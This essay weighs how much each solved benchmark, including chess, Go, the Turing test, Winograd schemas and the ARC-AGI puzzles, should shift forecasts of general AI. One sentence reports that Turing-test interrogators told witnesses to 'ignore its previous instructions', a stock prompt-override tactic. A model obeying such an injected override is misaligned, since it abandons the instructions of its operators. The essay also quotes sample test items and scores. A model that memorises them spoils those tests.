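It can be hard to tell in advance that a task doesn't require general intelligence. *The AI Progress Paradox* points out that in the early days of computing, the only known chess players were people, who also have general intelligence. Programmers had no easy way of learning that chess doesn't require general intelligence until they built a machine that could play chess and do nothing else.

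Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, make a similar point about research. Researchers used to argue that serious progress in chess would produce techniques for real-world problems, to which the paper's answer is "well, no". It also observes that arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving fell into disuse as indicators of intelligence once machines outperformed people at them. The three researchers propose testing AI systems on many different games instead. They start from a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

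Intelligence of an agent = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, such as a game, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. Since nobody can compute K in general, Schaul and his colleagues replace it with the length of an actual description plus the logarithm of the time needed to run the environment. They estimate the sum by drawing games at random and giving the agent limited time on each.

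If rewards run from 0 to 1, perfect play in a game that takes more than 20 bits to describe adds less than a millionth to the total. Chess takes far more than 20 bits to describe, so by this measure it never deserved much weight. But the same is true of any other test of comparable complexity, including the ones AI still fails.

A forecaster who discounts chess should therefore doubt the unsolved tests too. If people wrongly thought that chess required general intelligence, they may be making the same mistake about some unsolved tasks, which special methods may solve sooner than expected. *The AI Progress Paradox* agrees and warns that particular tasks may be solved unexpectedly quickly. Discounting solved and unsolved tests equally leaves the timeline unchanged, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

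However, a uniform discount on known tests doesn't account for requirements that nobody has thought of yet. The essay's main example is self-driving cars. Developers had to put cars on real roads to learn that people would disable them by placing traffic cones on their hoods, or that one would drive into wet concrete. Such discoveries add to the distance left, but they don't necessarily go on forever. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Forecasters still have to allow for such discoveries, and chess gives little idea of how much.

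### AlphaGo

In 1997, Go was the best-known game that computers had not mastered. According to Smithsonian Magazine, critics responded to Deep Blue by saying that chess had been relatively easy for a computer and that the true test was Go, which people thought involved intuition and a sense of beauty. The astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. The technology forecaster Paul Saffo had already asked in 1996 what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested playing Go or preparing a tax return that wouldn't trigger an audit.

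DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. *Computer Go*, an online history of Go programs, records that AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. That was 19 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found good rules for scoring a position. Like chess programs, AlphaGo searched a tree of moves, but it learned to evaluate them. DeepMind trained one neural network on the games of strong human players to suggest promising moves, then improved it by having it play against itself. A second network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from a position. The two networks let AlphaGo concentrate its search on a small part of the tree.

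DeepMind went on to remove most of the remaining human input. A version it revealed in October 2017 learned Go only by playing itself. Two months later, AlphaZero used a single method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. In 2019, MuZero planned its moves without being given the rules, and it also learned dozens of Atari video games. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so no single trained system could play them all, but the learning method was much more general than Deep Blue's approach.

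### Was Go discounted for the same reasons?

In 1997 a New York Times writer said that a decent Go program would need to recognise subtle patterns and draw on the intuitive knowledge that is "the hallmark of human intelligence". A win over a human champion, the writer said, would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". The writer recalled these words after AlphaGo beat Lee, in *To Beat Go Champion, Google’s Program Needed a Human Army* (The New York Times, 2016; also carried by Deccan Herald), but gave the glory to "the human brains that pulled it off", since Lee had been "playing against an army".

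That reason would apply to any machine people build, including an AGI. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* had made the same point after the chess match, declaring the chief meaning of Deep Blue to be that "human beings are champion machine builders". In this case at least, it seems the same discount was applied to Go without a check on whether AlphaGo's method was as narrow as Deep Blue's. A check would have favoured AlphaGo, because its networks did roughly what the writer had said in 1997 a Go program would need to do. However, two pieces of journalism are weak evidence of how AI researchers reacted.

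Other people could discount Go without contradicting themselves. In 1996, Searle dismissed chess as mathematically trivial because both players have perfect information and every position has an optimal move. The same is true of Go, so anyone who accepted his reasoning then had already discounted Go 20 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

Deciding in 1997 exactly how much a Go victory should count would also have been a mistake. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* reports that Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, later proposed using the same approach for Go. If a machine built that way had beaten Lee, the Go victory would have deserved much the same discount as the chess victory.

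### What forecasters should have concluded

Deep Blue's win in 1997 should have affected forecasters differently depending on what they believed before. Someone who had counted rising chess ratings as progress towards general reasoning should have stopped counting them and lengthened their estimate of the time left until AGI, because general reasoning still had to be built. Someone who agreed with Davis in 1979 had little to change. Once people knew the method, the win had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a hand-built chess machine with very fast chips was about as probable if AGI was far away as if it was near.

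The forecaster also had good reason to put little confidence in an estimate of a hundred years for Go, because experts had made large errors in both directions about chess. Simon's prediction was 30 years too early, while McDermott told his students in 1996 that computers wouldn't challenge the best players for many years.

In March 2016, AlphaGo deserved more credit as a step toward AGI than Deep Blue had. It had learned a kind of judgement that people can't write down as rules, and the lack of such judgement was holding AI back in many other areas. But it had studied human games and played only Go, so a forecaster should have shortened their timeline to AGI moderately and watched whether the method worked elsewhere with less human help. By the end of 2017 the method had done so, which justified shortening the timeline again.

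The method still deserved only limited credit, because DeepMind's programs could practise on millions of simulated games with unambiguous results, and most human work has no equivalent. When DeepMind applied AlphaZero's approach beyond games, its clearest successes were on problems whose solutions could be checked automatically, such as finding faster ways to multiply matrices in 2022 and writing formal proofs in 2024. Language models, which are much more general, came mainly from separate research on training networks to predict text. A forecaster who looked only at games in 2016 could have correctly expected faster progress but missed where most of it would come from.

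## The Turing test and the Winograd schemas

Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, which is why specialised programs could master them. A conversation can turn to any subject, so many people expected it to require a more general system. The Turing test, which uses open conversation, and the Winograd schemas, which use single sentences, are both based on that expectation.

### What Turing proposed

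Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He replaced it with an imitation game, because settling it by the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Then a machine takes the man's place, and the question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. In the usual modern version, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine and tries to pick out the person.

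Turing treated success in the imitation game as good enough evidence of thinking, but not as a requirement for it. He accepted that a machine might think in a very unhuman way and so lose the game, but he replied that nobody need worry about this if a machine did play well.

Turing also forecast that by the end of the century, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, and that educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. The second forecast is the reverse of the AI effect, since he expected people to widen their idea of thinking as machines improved. But he didn't say what a partial success would mean, so forecasters had no guidance on how much progress a machine had made if it fooled a quarter of its interrogators.

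### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in a user's message and fitting them into ready-made replies. Some people credited it with human qualities anyway, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. PARRY (1972) used similar methods to imitate a patient with schizophrenia. From the early 1990s, programs competed every year for the Loebner Prize by trying to convince a panel of judges that they were human. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the organisers never awarded the grand prize, reserved for a robust pass, and the competition ended in 2020.

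In June 2014 the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* announced that Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had become the first to pass the test. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that, in five-minute online chats, it convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human.

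The organisers required a program to fool more than 30% of the judges, a pass mark they took from Turing's first forecast, though he had never proposed it as one. If Goostman had fooled nine judges instead of ten, it would have scored exactly 30% and failed. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, a blog about the tests, reports that the program had already convinced 29.17% of judges in 2012, just below the threshold, so the "historic milestone" two years later was a small improvement.

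Critics objected at once. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported the complaint that the boy's age and nationality served to excuse odd answers. The blog post *Turing Test 2014* (2014) called the test "more of a gimmick". In *Chattbot Eugene passes Turing test* (2014), the science writer Bennie Mols doubted that Turing would have considered Goostman intelligent, and noted that even the futurist Ray Kurzweil was critical. Kurzweil had a reason to accept the result, because in 2002 he had bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass by 2029. But their rules required three judges to each interview every candidate for two hours, far longer than Goostman's five-minute chats.

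### The experiments of Jones and Bergen

Large language models made the test worth running again. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen began with a two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on its instructions, and ELIZA's was 22%. Their follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), explains why they kept including ELIZA. A system can do well because it imitates people skilfully or because the interrogators are credulous, and interrogators who reliably recognise ELIZA as a machine at least do not accept every system as human.

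The three-party version is harder to pass because the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a person. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first time a model passed. The final version of the paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer experiment.

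The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. A system's win rate is the share of rounds in which the interrogator chose it over the person, so a 50% win rate means that interrogators did no better than chance.

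The language models got one of two prompts. The plain prompt told the model it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and added background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In the later experiment, 205 online workers played for 15 minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

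| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5, persona | | | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | |

Across both five-minute groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person 73% of the time, a clear pass by any standard Turing mentioned. LLaMa's pass is less certain. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate isn't significantly below 50%, and a small sample makes passing easier. LLaMa won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates, so its true win rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 55%.

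ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, scored 27% among online workers, within a few points of the mark that made Goostman famous in 2014.

GPT-4o could write working software and answer questions on almost any academic subject, yet with the plain prompt it did no better than ELIZA on the Turing test. GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% when it was given a character to play, although its general abilities were the same both times. The test therefore can't be a good measure of general ability.

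That is a good reason to discount the pass, but also to discount the decades of failure before it. In 2020, a forecaster who took the unclaimed Loebner grand prize as a sign that AGI was far away was relying on the same poor measure.

### What the interrogators were judging

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly explained their verdicts by citing style and the flow of the conversation. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they explained that the witness didn't know something any AI would know. Interrogators also did well when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either tactic, and those who did may have been better at the game.

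After these results, Benjamin Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that seeing how machines pass "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He added that the models won by making human mistakes, which wasn't the kind of intelligence he thought Turing had in mind. In Turing's own sample dialogue, however, the machine waits about 30 seconds and then gets an addition wrong, and Turing explains that a machine playing the game would make errors on purpose.

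Bergen's remark looks like retroactive devaluation, since he revised his view of the test after a machine passed it. But he and Jones had warned about credulous interrogators a year earlier, and the new reason for doubt came from thousands of messages that nobody could have read beforehand. They also still give the result some credit, arguing that simple tricks can't fully explain it because a system that passes must seem more human than half the real people it is compared with.

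This argument is weaker than it looks, because if interrogators judge by slang and typing errors, a machine told to use slang can be judged human more often than people who were given no such advice. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. A fairer comparison would give the human witnesses the same instructions, or use interrogators who had practised with feedback.

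### Who had doubted the test beforehand

Many philosophers rejected the Turing test long before a machine could pass it. In 1964 Keith Gunderson compared it to a game in which a person has to guess whether a man or a box of rocks is stepping on their toe through a hole in a wall. The rocks might do this perfectly without imitating anything important about a man. In 1980 John Searle described someone who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rule book, and so passes for a speaker without understanding a word. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. It would pass by looking up answers, and Block thought it obviously had no intelligence.

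The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1995 that the Turing test was harming their field by making imitation its goal. Robert French had objected in 1990 that the test was too hard. He proposed asking witnesses to rate made-up words as names for, say, a breakfast cereal. He argued that the answers depend on a lifetime of half-conscious associations, so only a machine that had lived as people do could give convincing ones.

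None of the first five would be moving the goalposts if they dismissed GPT-4.5's result. French's view, however, implies that a pass should be very impressive, so someone who held it in 1990 should either give the 2025 result considerable credit or explain what was wrong with the view. The likely explanation is that text written by millions of people contains many of the associations French had in mind. Learning this gave forecasters one less reason to think that machines would need bodies and childhoods. But Jones and Bergen's interrogators seldom asked questions as sharp as French's, so his version of the test remains harder than the one GPT-4.5 passed.

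*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) made a general version of the objection a month before the first pass. It argues that inferring a system's method from its success on a test is a logical fallacy, because the system could have used either a general method or one that works only on that test. Success indeed doesn't prove which method was used, but a forecaster needs only to know whether success is more likely if general methods exist than if they don't.

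Before the three-party results came in, Gonçalves (2024) argued in *Passed the Turing Test* that language models could pass, because ordinary people found them humanlike in conversation. In a later discussion of *Large language models pass the Turing test* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter refused to use the word "passed" until a system had met further conditions. Anyone who had insisted on the Kurzweil–Kapor rules since 2002 could also refuse without changing their standard.

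There is less evidence about the public. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) quotes the writer Deni Ellis Béchard's remark that GPT-4.5's pass "barely made the news". That could mean people had stopped valuing the test. It could equally mean that nobody was surprised after two years of using ChatGPT, in which case people had already credited AI with the ability to pass before it did.

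### The Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted a test that didn't reward deception or depend on a judge's impressions. He proposed one in 2011 and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. They named it after Terry Winograd, who had used the first example in work on language understanding around 1970. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the change switches what a pronoun refers to:

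- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. Grammar allows either reading. A person gets both right by knowing that a thing has to be smaller than whatever it goes into. A program that always picks the trophy gets one sentence right and the other wrong, which is no better than guessing.

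The designers chose questions that a reader would find obvious but that a program couldn't easily answer from statistics about which words occur together. Levesque claimed that anything able to answer them without exploiting accidental hints in the wording would very probably be thinking in the full human sense, and few test-makers have claimed as much in advance.

The Winograd schemas seemed hard for AI at first. In a 2016 contest with a $25,000 prize for reaching 90%, the best entry got 58%. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google tried language models. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate ("because the trophy is too big", "because the suitcase is too big") and chose the sentence to which the model gave the higher probability. This raised the score on the standard set of 273 questions to about 64%. By 2019 a model called RoBERTa, after training on similar problems, had reached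 90%, only a few points below human scores.

That training used WinoGrande, which Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI had built to find out whether such scores reflected common sense or flaws in a small, hand-made test. They paid online workers to write roughly 44,000 problems, mostly in pairs, using randomly chosen words as prompts to keep the subjects varied. Other workers checked that each problem had a clear answer that word association alone didn't give away.

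The researchers then filtered the problems by machine. They turned each one into a list of numbers with RoBERTa, trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the data and tested them on the rest. If the classifiers kept getting a problem right, it probably contained a hidden pattern, so the researchers removed that problem and repeated the process. They drew the test questions from the roughly 12,000 problems that remained.

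People scored 94% on WinoGrande, while the best model initially scored 79%. A Google model trained on the problems reached 96% in 2022, and in 2023 GPT-4 scored 87.5% after seeing only five examples.

### Contamination and other explanations

One objection to these scores was contamination, meaning that the questions had appeared in the models' training text. This was partly true of the original schemas, since OpenAI's researchers reported in 2020 that 132 of them were in GPT-3's training data. But GPT-3 scored only 2.6 percentage points lower on the questions the researchers judged clean, so memorisation explained little of a score near 90%.

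Other checks gave stronger reasons to doubt the scores. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues showed that about one in seven of the original questions could be answered by association, and language models did much better on those than on the rest. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model solved both sentences of a pair, which lowers the score expected from guessing to 25%. Under this rule, popular models without special training on such problems did no better than chance. In 2025 Ine Gevers and colleagues reworded WinoGrande sentences, and every model they tested did worse on the new wording, though they too found that memorisation had little effect.

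So contamination was real but minor, and some of the apparent progress up to about 2021 was illusory for other reasons. Trichelair's group had already raised doubts when the best score was still around 64%, so it was a consistent critic.

The response of the test's supporters closely fits the pattern of retroactive devaluation. Davis and Morgenstern had helped design the test, and the psychologist Gary Marcus had promoted it in *The New Yorker* in 2013. In 2022 all three wrote a paper with Vid Kocijan and Thomas Lukasiewicz on the defeat of the challenge. They accepted that machines had beaten it but denied that the machines had acquired human common sense.

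People who discounted high scores on the Winograd schemas could point out that the test was always meant to exclude solutions based on word statistics. But a language model learns everything it knows from text, so a broad reading of that condition would rule out every language model, whatever its abilities. The results on paired and reworded sentences are a better defence, because they show specific ways in which high-scoring models fell short of people. That defence would no longer apply to a model that solved both sentences of every pair, however they were worded.

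Either way, the designers expected the schemas to be hard for methods based on text, and such methods solved them within a decade. That mistake matters for timelines and, as with chess, is a reason to doubt the next test too.

### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026 four scholars argued that the finish line was already behind us. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, started from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. (One of the four is the linguist Leon Bergen, not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test experiments.)

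The case that language models already have general intelligence draws on more than the Turing test. Erika Johnson's article for the University of California describes three levels of evidence. The first is the Turing-test level, with basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is the expert level, with gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is the superhuman level, which includes revolutionary scientific discoveries that few people ever make. The article holds that language models have met the first two, and that demanding the third confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

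Their best argument is that machines and people should be judged by the same standard. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them, people judge one another's intelligence from "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" without looking inside anyone's head, and credit strangers with general intelligence on far weaker evidence than there is for language models. A critic who rejects a machine because it sometimes makes things up, lacks a body or needs a great deal of data to learn should explain why the same standard doesn't count against people with false memories, Stephen Hawking, or a chess master who took ten years to get good.

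Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro replied in *Nature*. In a longer version, which Marcus published as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that benchmarks cover narrow skills and that developers can train for them. They say current models lack the robustness and ability to adapt to new situations that earlier definitions of AGI required. They also cite economic studies that find AI has had modest effects so far, and argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, as when pigeons learn to sort photographs with people in them from photographs without.

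Marcus has been consistent about the Turing test. In 2014 he dismissed Goostman's success as evasion and proposed that machines should instead watch a television programme and answer questions about it. The reply uses Goostman as its example of a gamed test, which is a fair description of Goostman but does little to discount GPT-4.5's result. Goostman fooled a third of its judges, whereas interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human nearly three times out of four.

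The strongest part of the reply answers the demand for equal treatment with evidence from an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while the models kept giving confident answers. A good rating is therefore a sign that a person also knows when not to judge, but it isn't a sign that a model does. Roitblat makes the same point about intelligence tests. A large vocabulary is informative about a child because it goes along with other abilities in children, but nobody has shown that it does in machines.

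This means that Chen and colleagues can't assume that a test has the same construct validity for machines as for people, though it doesn't imply that machines fail. Researchers can measure whether a model that scores high is also reliable on new problems, and the answer may change from one generation of models to the next.

The appeal to older definitions is less convincing. The reply cites Legg and Hutter's 2007 account, but their formula, which Schaul and his colleagues adapted for games, does not depend on how an agent earns its rewards. It therefore supports the demand for breadth but not the complaint about mechanisms. The comments on mathematics have also dated quickly. The reply played down AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős as recombinations of known techniques, sometimes applied to obscure questions, but AI has since settled some of the best-known problems in the subject.

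The philosopher Tim Maudlin took a firmer line in the discussion at Daily Nous. He returned to the example of the machine that looks up its answers and said that no output, however good, would by itself persuade him that such a system was intelligent. He thought that how a computer was built is relevant evidence and that ignoring it would be bad reasoning. That position is at least as old as Block's paper, so it isn't retroactive devaluation. Like Searle's remark about Watson, it has no bearing on when machines will be able to do what people do.

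Chen and colleagues and Marcus and his co-authors disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Chen and colleagues say that no single test is decisive and that evidence accumulates. Marcus and his co-authors say that benchmark success isn't sufficient, but they also grant that general intelligence would presumably bring strong benchmark performance. That is close to the position of *Pathways to AGI*, and a forecaster who holds it should still give passed tests some weight as evidence.

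## The ARC-AGI tests

Developers can build or train a system for chess, Go or the Winograd schemas, and a high score then reveals little about what else the system can do. François Chollet designed his puzzles to avoid this problem. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can "buy" any level of skill at a fixed task. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, he averages this quantity over a range of tasks:

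Intelligence = difficulty of generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation is harder when a system's preparation covers less of what it has to handle. If two systems reach the same skill after the same practice, the one that started with less knowledge counts as more intelligent. Deep Blue does badly by this definition, because its designers supplied almost all of its chess knowledge.

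Chollet also used the definition to answer McCorduck's complaint that critics keep saying "that's not thinking". Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that also works for other tasks. A machine may have reached the same level by another route. Chollet concluded that a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. Someone who accepts this can discount every solved game without being inconsistent, but should give credit to a system that passes a good test of learning.

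### How a puzzle works

Chollet's attempt at such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now known as ARC-AGI-1. It had 1,000 puzzles, of which he kept 200 private. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each pair with a "before" and an "after", and then a new "before" grid. The solver must work out the rule and draw the missing "after" grid.

In one of Chollet's illustrations, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. A simple puzzle of this kind might have two examples. In the first, four empty cells separate a red bar from a blue square to its right, and in the "after" grid the bar has moved four cells to the right. In the second, the bar is above the square with two empty rows between them, and it moves down two rows. In the test grid, the bar is below the square with six empty rows between them. "Move right" and "move four cells" fit only the first example.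 "Move towards the blue square until they touch" fits both, so the bar should move up six rows. The solver has three tries and gets credit only if every cell is correct.

The puzzles require no language or schooling. According to Chollet, they assume knowledge that objects hold together and persist, that agents have goals, and that small numbers and simple shapes behave in regular ways. This is close to what psychologists think people are born knowing.

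The human baseline was rough at first. Chollet reported that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* mentions a later figure of 85% for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the interviewer's doubt that these workers are average people. In 2024, Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University measured an average of about 64% on the harder public puzzles.

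### What the test's makers said in advance

In 2019 Chollet proposed that a machine that matched human scores on ARC could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that would normally require "human-level, human-like fluid intelligence". But he called this "highly speculative" and compared it to the AI pioneer Allen Newell's hopes for chess, which were not met. He also warned that the test might have "unintelligent shortcuts".

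In June 2024, Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop announced a contest with more than a million dollars in prizes. ARC Prize (2024), the organisation they set up to run it, called ARC-AGI "the only AI eval which measures general intelligence". It said that progress towards AGI had stalled, that scaling up language models would not enable them to learn new skills, and that a solution to the test was "on the critical path towards AGI". That month, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Chollet whether a score of 80% within a year would mean that language models were on track to become AGI. Chollet replied that he was "pretty skeptical" that they would score that high in that time.

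None of these statements included a promise that a passing system would be an AGI. Still, a reader of the 2024 announcement could reasonably have expected a high-scoring system to have general intelligence, since the test supposedly measured it.

### o3 and the first version

The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, scored about 20%. *ARC-AGI-2*, a paper on the test's second version, notes that developers then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score in early 2024 was only about 34%. The winning entry in that year's contest reached 53.5%.

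ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. A language-model system had passed the podcast host's 80% mark in six months, though only in the configuration that used more computing.

At the prices it now uses, ARC Prize estimates that the cheaper run cost about $26 a puzzle and the expensive one $4,560, compared with about $5 for a person. It has revised these estimates twice. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) lists an original figure of $6,677 for the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each.

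Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". But he also wrote that passing ARC-AGI "does not equate to achieving AGI", and that he didn't think o3 was AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. He expected the next version of the test to bring o3's score below 30%, while a smart person would still get over 95%.

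Chollet did not devalue his own test retroactively. In March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) still said the first version had pinpointed the moment when AI "moved beyond pure memorization". Chollet was reluctant to give up his view that scaling up language models wouldn't work. He argued that o3 proved the importance of new architecture, and suggested that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning for each puzzle, though he admitted that this suggestion was speculation. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize didn't know how much that had helped.

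People who thought AGI was far away because language models couldn't adapt to new problems should have shortened their timelines in December 2024. Models had gained that ability, at least on this kind of puzzle, within months of an announcement that progress had stalled.

### The case against o3's score

In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud deny that o3's score showed intelligence. Both work at Lab42, the Swiss institute that ran the ARC contests in 2022 and 2023. They argue that every puzzle's hidden rule combines a few basic operations, such as mirroring or recolouring, and that the example pairs show whether a proposed combination is correct. A program can therefore try huge numbers of combinations and check each one before it submits an answer. They attribute o3's success to this "massive trialling".

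For most problems outside ARC puzzles, people can't test a solution in advance and have no complete list of operations to combine. They first have to decide which features of the situation matter, whereas in an ARC puzzle that is already settled. Pfister and Jud conclude that o3's method can't be a basis for AGI. They define an agent as more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge.

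The objection is serious, but critics could have raised it in 2019. Chollet had suggested building a solver that would generate candidate rules from a list of basic operations, keep those that fitted the examples and submit the best three. He thought such a solver would be a major advance if it reached human level. Of the people who dropped the test once o3 passed, only those who had expected it to resist such a search were devaluing it retroactively.

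If high scores depended on enormous numbers of trials, they should have stayed expensive. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, from 2026, reports that Opus 4.8 also scored 88% on the first version of the test at $0.67 a puzzle, about 6,800 times cheaper than o3, which scored 87.5%. Falling prices explain some of this, but the model probably also needed far fewer attempts. It may be better at spotting rules in general, or it may just have had more practice with ARC puzzles, and we can't tell which from the cost alone.

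### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released the second version in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but used puzzles in which several rules interact, a rule changes with context, or the solver must infer what a symbol means. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 members of the public and kept those that at least two people solved within two tries. It therefore gives the human score as 100%, although the average participant solved about 60%.

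The version of o3 that OpenAI later released, which differed from the one ARC Prize had tested in December, scored only about 3%, so Chollet's forecast was right. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize published the first three results below in December 2025, and the fourth comes from its 2026 test of Opus 4.8.

| System on ARC-AGI-2 | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2025 contest | 24% | $0.20 |
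| Best commercial model, late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Best commercial model with added problem-solving software, late 2025 | 54% | $30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 72% | $2.74 |

By December 2026, even the contest entries, which have to run offline on limited hardware, had caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

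There were good reasons to discount some of this progress. *ARC Prize 2025* found that AI reasoning still depended on how well a model's training covered the subject, and warned of a new kind of contamination. One Gemini model translated the numbers in a grid into the correct ARC colours although its instructions never mentioned colours, so it had probably seen a lot of ARC data. Even without memorising any of the test's answers, such a model has had practice that the test was supposed to exclude.

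The systems' methods also support part of Pfister and Jud's argument. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents write programs that might produce the right grids and test them on the examples, and another agent then revises the answers. Faisal mentions a network trained from scratch that scored 35.69% with only 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Large commercial models had struggled to match that score a year earlier. This result suggests that a moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence of general ability, as ELIZA's score did for the Turing test.

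According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (November 2025), people had for years seen ARC as "a true test of fluid intelligence", and scores rose because of the "relentless optimization machinery" of AI laboratories. Optimisation explains part of the rise, but developers had been optimising for ARC since 2020 without much success, so something about the models must have changed too.

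### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The score depends on how many actions a system uses compared with people, so a system that tries everything scores badly, which removes the loophole that Pfister and Jud described.

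ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve all the games. It paid each participant $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that all AI systems scored below 1% when the benchmark launched, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also scored no higher than 1%. Opus 4.8 then set a record of 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.8%.

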